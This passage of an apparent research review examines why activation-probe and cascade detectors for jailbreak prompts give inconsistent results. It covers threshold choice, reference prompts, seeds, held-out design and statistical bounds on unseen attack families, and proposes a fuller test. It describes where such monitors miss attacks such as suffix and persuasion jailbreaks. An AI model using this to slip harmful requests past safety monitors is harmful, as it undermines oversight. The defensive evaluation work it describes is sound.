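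The choice of examples can have an even larger effect. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on four older chat models and 12 attack families. One detector, MTK, compares each prompt's activations with those of 1,600 reference prompts, half of them harmless and half malicious. On Mistral 7B, the researchers repeatedly redrew the references at random from the same sources, keeping the test prompts fixed. Detection of SAA, an attack that adds a suffix to the request, ranged from 0% to 100%. Two teams could therefore use the same detector correctly and publish opposite results.

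A single random seed can also give unusually good results. Across 50 random seeds, the seeds in MTK's public release gave the highest average AUROC on three of the four models and the second highest on the other. Tehabsim and colleagues draw no conclusion about how MTK's developers chose those seeds, but recommend reporting results for several seeds.

Adding examples of a missed attack doesn't always help either. The team replaced 200 of MTK's malicious references with prompts resembling SAA. On Llama 3, detection of SAA rose from 0.2% to 100%, while average detection of the other 11 families fell from 79% to 73%. On Mistral, detection of SAA fell from 44% to 32%, and detection of the other families fell from 47% to 10%.

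### Passing uncertain cases to a language model

Kramár and colleagues' cascade lets through prompts that the probe scores below a threshold τ₁, flags those above a higher threshold τ₂, and sends the rest to a language model. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the second stage, the cascade cost about one fiftieth as much as Flash alone. The paper gives the share of prompts sent to the second stage as 8% in one place and about 3% in another.

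A cascade can't catch an attack that the probe confidently classifies as harmless. Suppose 10% of attacks score below τ₁, 30% fall between the thresholds, and the language model misses 20% of the attacks it reads. The cascade then misses 10% + (30% × 20%) = 16% of attacks. Sending more prompts to the language model means the probe alone misses fewer attacks, but in the Gemini study, doing so beyond a certain point increased the overall error, because the probe was sometimes right when the language model was wrong.

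The language model's misses suggest that some of these attacks are difficult for any detector. Flash missed 20.7% of the red-teaming prompts and 13.5% of the multi-turn attacks, and it missed more of the existing jailbreaks than the selected probe did. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the larger model, missed more attacks than Flash in all five categories, including 33.9% of the red-teaming prompts, but it raised fewer false alarms in all four harmless categories. Pro seems to behave as if it had a higher threshold for calling a prompt harmful. The team tried eight other instructions, and none reduced both misses and false alarms.

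### The threshold

If a test set contains only harmful prompts, a probe's accuracy is the share that score above its threshold. Suppose harmful training prompts score 2, harmless ones score −2 and the threshold is 0. A new style of writing then lowers every score by 3, so harmful prompts score −1 and harmless ones −5. Accuracy on the harmful prompts falls to 0%, even though a threshold of −3 would perfectly separate them from harmless prompts in the same style. A shift like this may explain part of the near-zero accuracy of Wang and colleagues' worst probes.

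A shifted threshold is still a real failure for a developer, because nobody can correct it before seeing the new style, and the correction may cause other errors. In the example, a threshold of −3 would flag every harmless prompt written in the old style, because those prompts score −2.

For the same reason, a low miss rate means little without the false positive rate. The linear probe with a moving average missed only 3.0% of existing jailbreaks, so it would have looked almost as good as the selected probe in a test on jailbreaks alone. But it flagged 75.4% of harmless multi-turn security conversations (probably 46 of 61, because all the rates for that test are multiples of 1/61). The comparison with the mean-pooled version doesn't isolate the effect of the threshold, because the two probes also pool their scores differently.

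An appendix to the Gemini study comes closer to isolating the effect of the threshold. When choosing thresholds, the researchers originally gave missed attacks one fifth of the weight they later settled on, which led to stricter thresholds for flagging prompts. With the original weight, the selected probe flagged 0.2% of ordinary coding prompts, compared with 0.7% with the final weight. It missed 7.7% of existing jailbreaks instead of 2.4%, and 69.6% of red-teaming prompts instead of 42.5%. Some of the change may come from the random starting points, because the team also used these weights to choose them.

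Tehabsim and colleagues kept each detector fixed and changed only its threshold. They first set it to flag 5% of harmless prompts from Dolly, a curated set of instructions, then 5% and finally 1% of harmless prompts from real users in ToxicChat. The table shows a linear probe's average detection rate over the 12 attack families, in per cent.

| Model | AUROC | Detection, 5% of Dolly | Detection, 5% of ToxicChat | Detection, 1% of ToxicChat |
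|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.950 | 95.4 | 70.5 | 36.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.938 | 88.0 | 68.3 | 41.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.881 | 76.5 | 50.6 | 28.6 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.889 | 76.5 | 40.3 | 18.8 |

On Llama 2, the same probe caught either 95% or 36% of the same attacks, depending on the threshold. The threshold that caught 95% also produced many more false alarms than the researchers had intended. Across the four models, the thresholds set on Dolly flagged 12% to 20% of ToxicChat prompts instead of the intended 5%.

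Studies can disagree because of a small difference in threshold if an attack's scores lie close together. On Llama 2, MTK caught 11% of SAA prompts at a threshold that flagged 5.4% of harmless prompts, and 100% at one that flagged 7.6%. Its AUROC of 0.94 for this attack did not reflect this jump. The thresholds needed for Fomin's withheld datasets also varied widely, from 0.01 to 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1. At the default of 0.5, Fomin's Llama probe caught 71% of jailbreaks and flagged 6.8% of harmless prompts. At a threshold that flagged only 0.4% of harmless prompts, it caught 20% of jailbreaks.

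Some failures don't depend on the threshold. On Llama 3, Tehabsim and colleagues' linear probe had an AUROC of only 0.586 for SAA, so it ranked these attacks above harmless prompts only slightly more often than chance. Yet a simple measure that flags text to which a language model assigns low probability caught every SAA prompt on that model, though it did badly on attacks written in fluent language.

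### What researchers withhold

Studies that report results on "held-out" data may have withheld very different things. The table gives an example of each kind. These examples use different measures, so their results are not directly comparable.

| Withheld from training | What training can still include | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Individual prompts | Other prompts from the same dataset | Fomin's Llama probe had an AUROC of 0.996 |
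| Harmful requests | The same tactic with other requests | Shah and colleagues' training stopped every jailbreak in the test on Qwen3 8B |
| Datasets | The same tactic from another source | Fomin's Llama probe had an AUROC of 0.912 |
| Attack families | The same requests with other tactics | Kirch and colleagues' probes predicted jailbreak success with 41% to 79% average accuracy |
| Combinations | Each part in other combinations | Radouane and colleagues' Llama probe identified question types with 99.9% accuracy |

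Withholding a dataset from training is a weak test of generalisation if a similar dataset remains. AdvBench and HarmBench both contain plain harmful requests, and Fomin found that they lie close together in activation space. Average accuracy on the two was 71% when Fomin withheld one at a time, but 45% when both were missing from training. For jailbreak datasets, withholding the whole category lowered accuracy by only one point. Accuracy on the malicious emails rose by 10 points when two related datasets were also missing, so withholding more data does not always make a test harder.

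Anthropic's test held out the attacks of individual red-teamers, rather than whole datasets or tactics. This is closer to what happens after a product's release, but different people can think of the same tactic. Without a count of the new tactics, we can't tell from the result how well the probe handles new attack families.

### How much a few families can show

Testing thousands of prompts from a few attack families gives precise results for those families but says little about others. Suppose researchers decide in advance that a detector fails on a family if it catches less than 90% of its prompts at a fixed threshold. Let p be the share of all families on which it would fail. If they test n randomly chosen families, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

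p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For six families, this gives 1 − 0.607 = 39.3%.

| Withheld families, none failed | 95% upper bound on the failure rate for further families |
|---|---|
| 2 | 78% |
| 4 | 53% |
| 6 | 39% |
| 12 | 22% |
| 35 | 8% |
| 59 | 5% |

The true rate at which further families get through could be zero, but six successes are too few to rule out a rate as high as 39%. If one of the six families had got through, the upper bound would be 58%.

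Smith and colleagues withheld only two jailbreaks, so even perfect detection of both would leave an upper bound of 78% on the failure rate for further jailbreaks. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) reports that its detector caught 99.98% of attacks when the researchers withheld each of four families in turn, with about 1,000 attacks in each test. Because these attacks represent only four families, the bound for further families is 53%. If all 4,000 or so attacks were independent samples of future attacks, the failure rate would almost certainly be well below 1%. Chen and colleagues tested their steering defence on six families, and Kirch and colleagues collected 35 attack methods.

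Tehabsim and colleagues' 12 jailbreak families provide less evidence than 12 unrelated families would. Three are versions of one persuasion technique, written by different language models, and two others, PAIR and TAP, are closely related. Counting each of these groups as one family leaves nine, and the upper bound on the failure rate after no failures would rise from 22% to 28%.

The calculation also assumes that past and future attack families are random samples from the same population. Attackers who adapt to a detector break this assumption, so the true failure rate can exceed any bound calculated from older attacks.

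### A test that would separate the causes

To find out why results differ, researchers could place the same harmful and harmless requests in templates from about 60 attack families. They would withhold one family at a time, along with its close relatives, and train a detector on the rest. The detectors would share most of their training data, so their results would not be fully independent, but the test would cover far more families than most current studies do.

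For each withheld family, the researchers would train probes on two datasets. One would pair harmful prompts from one collection with harmless prompts from another, as many studies do. The other would put both harmful and harmless requests in every training template. For each dataset, they would compare probes that read the last token, the mean or a rolling window. They would also train a reference probe on examples from the withheld family and run text-only classifiers on the same prompts.

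Researchers who wanted comparable results would set every threshold on ordinary traffic before scoring any attacks. To set a false positive rate of 0.1%, they would need about 100,000 ordinary prompts, which would produce around 100 false alarms, because a sample of 1,000 would produce only about one. They would report detection and false alarms at that threshold, including false alarms on harmless requests written in the withheld jailbreak template. They would also report AUROC against one shared set of harmless prompts, as David and Fomin do, so that differences between attack families come only from the attacks.

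| Result for a withheld family | Most likely cause of the failure |
|---|---|
| Detection rises sharply if the threshold moves slightly | Threshold |
| Another readout succeeds with the same training data | Readout |
| The same readout succeeds with harmful and harmless requests in every template | Training data |
| Only the reference probe succeeds | What the probe learned from other families does not transfer |
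| The reference probe fails too | The activations lack the signal, or this type of probe can't read it |

The researchers would then fix their settings and repeat the test on families published over the following year. If activations reveal harmful intent however it is disguised, a rolling-window probe trained on the balanced data should catch nearly all of the new families. If probes fail mainly because they learn surface patterns, balancing the data should help much more than changing the readout. If known examples cannot cover every new failure, some new families should get past every probe except one trained on that family.
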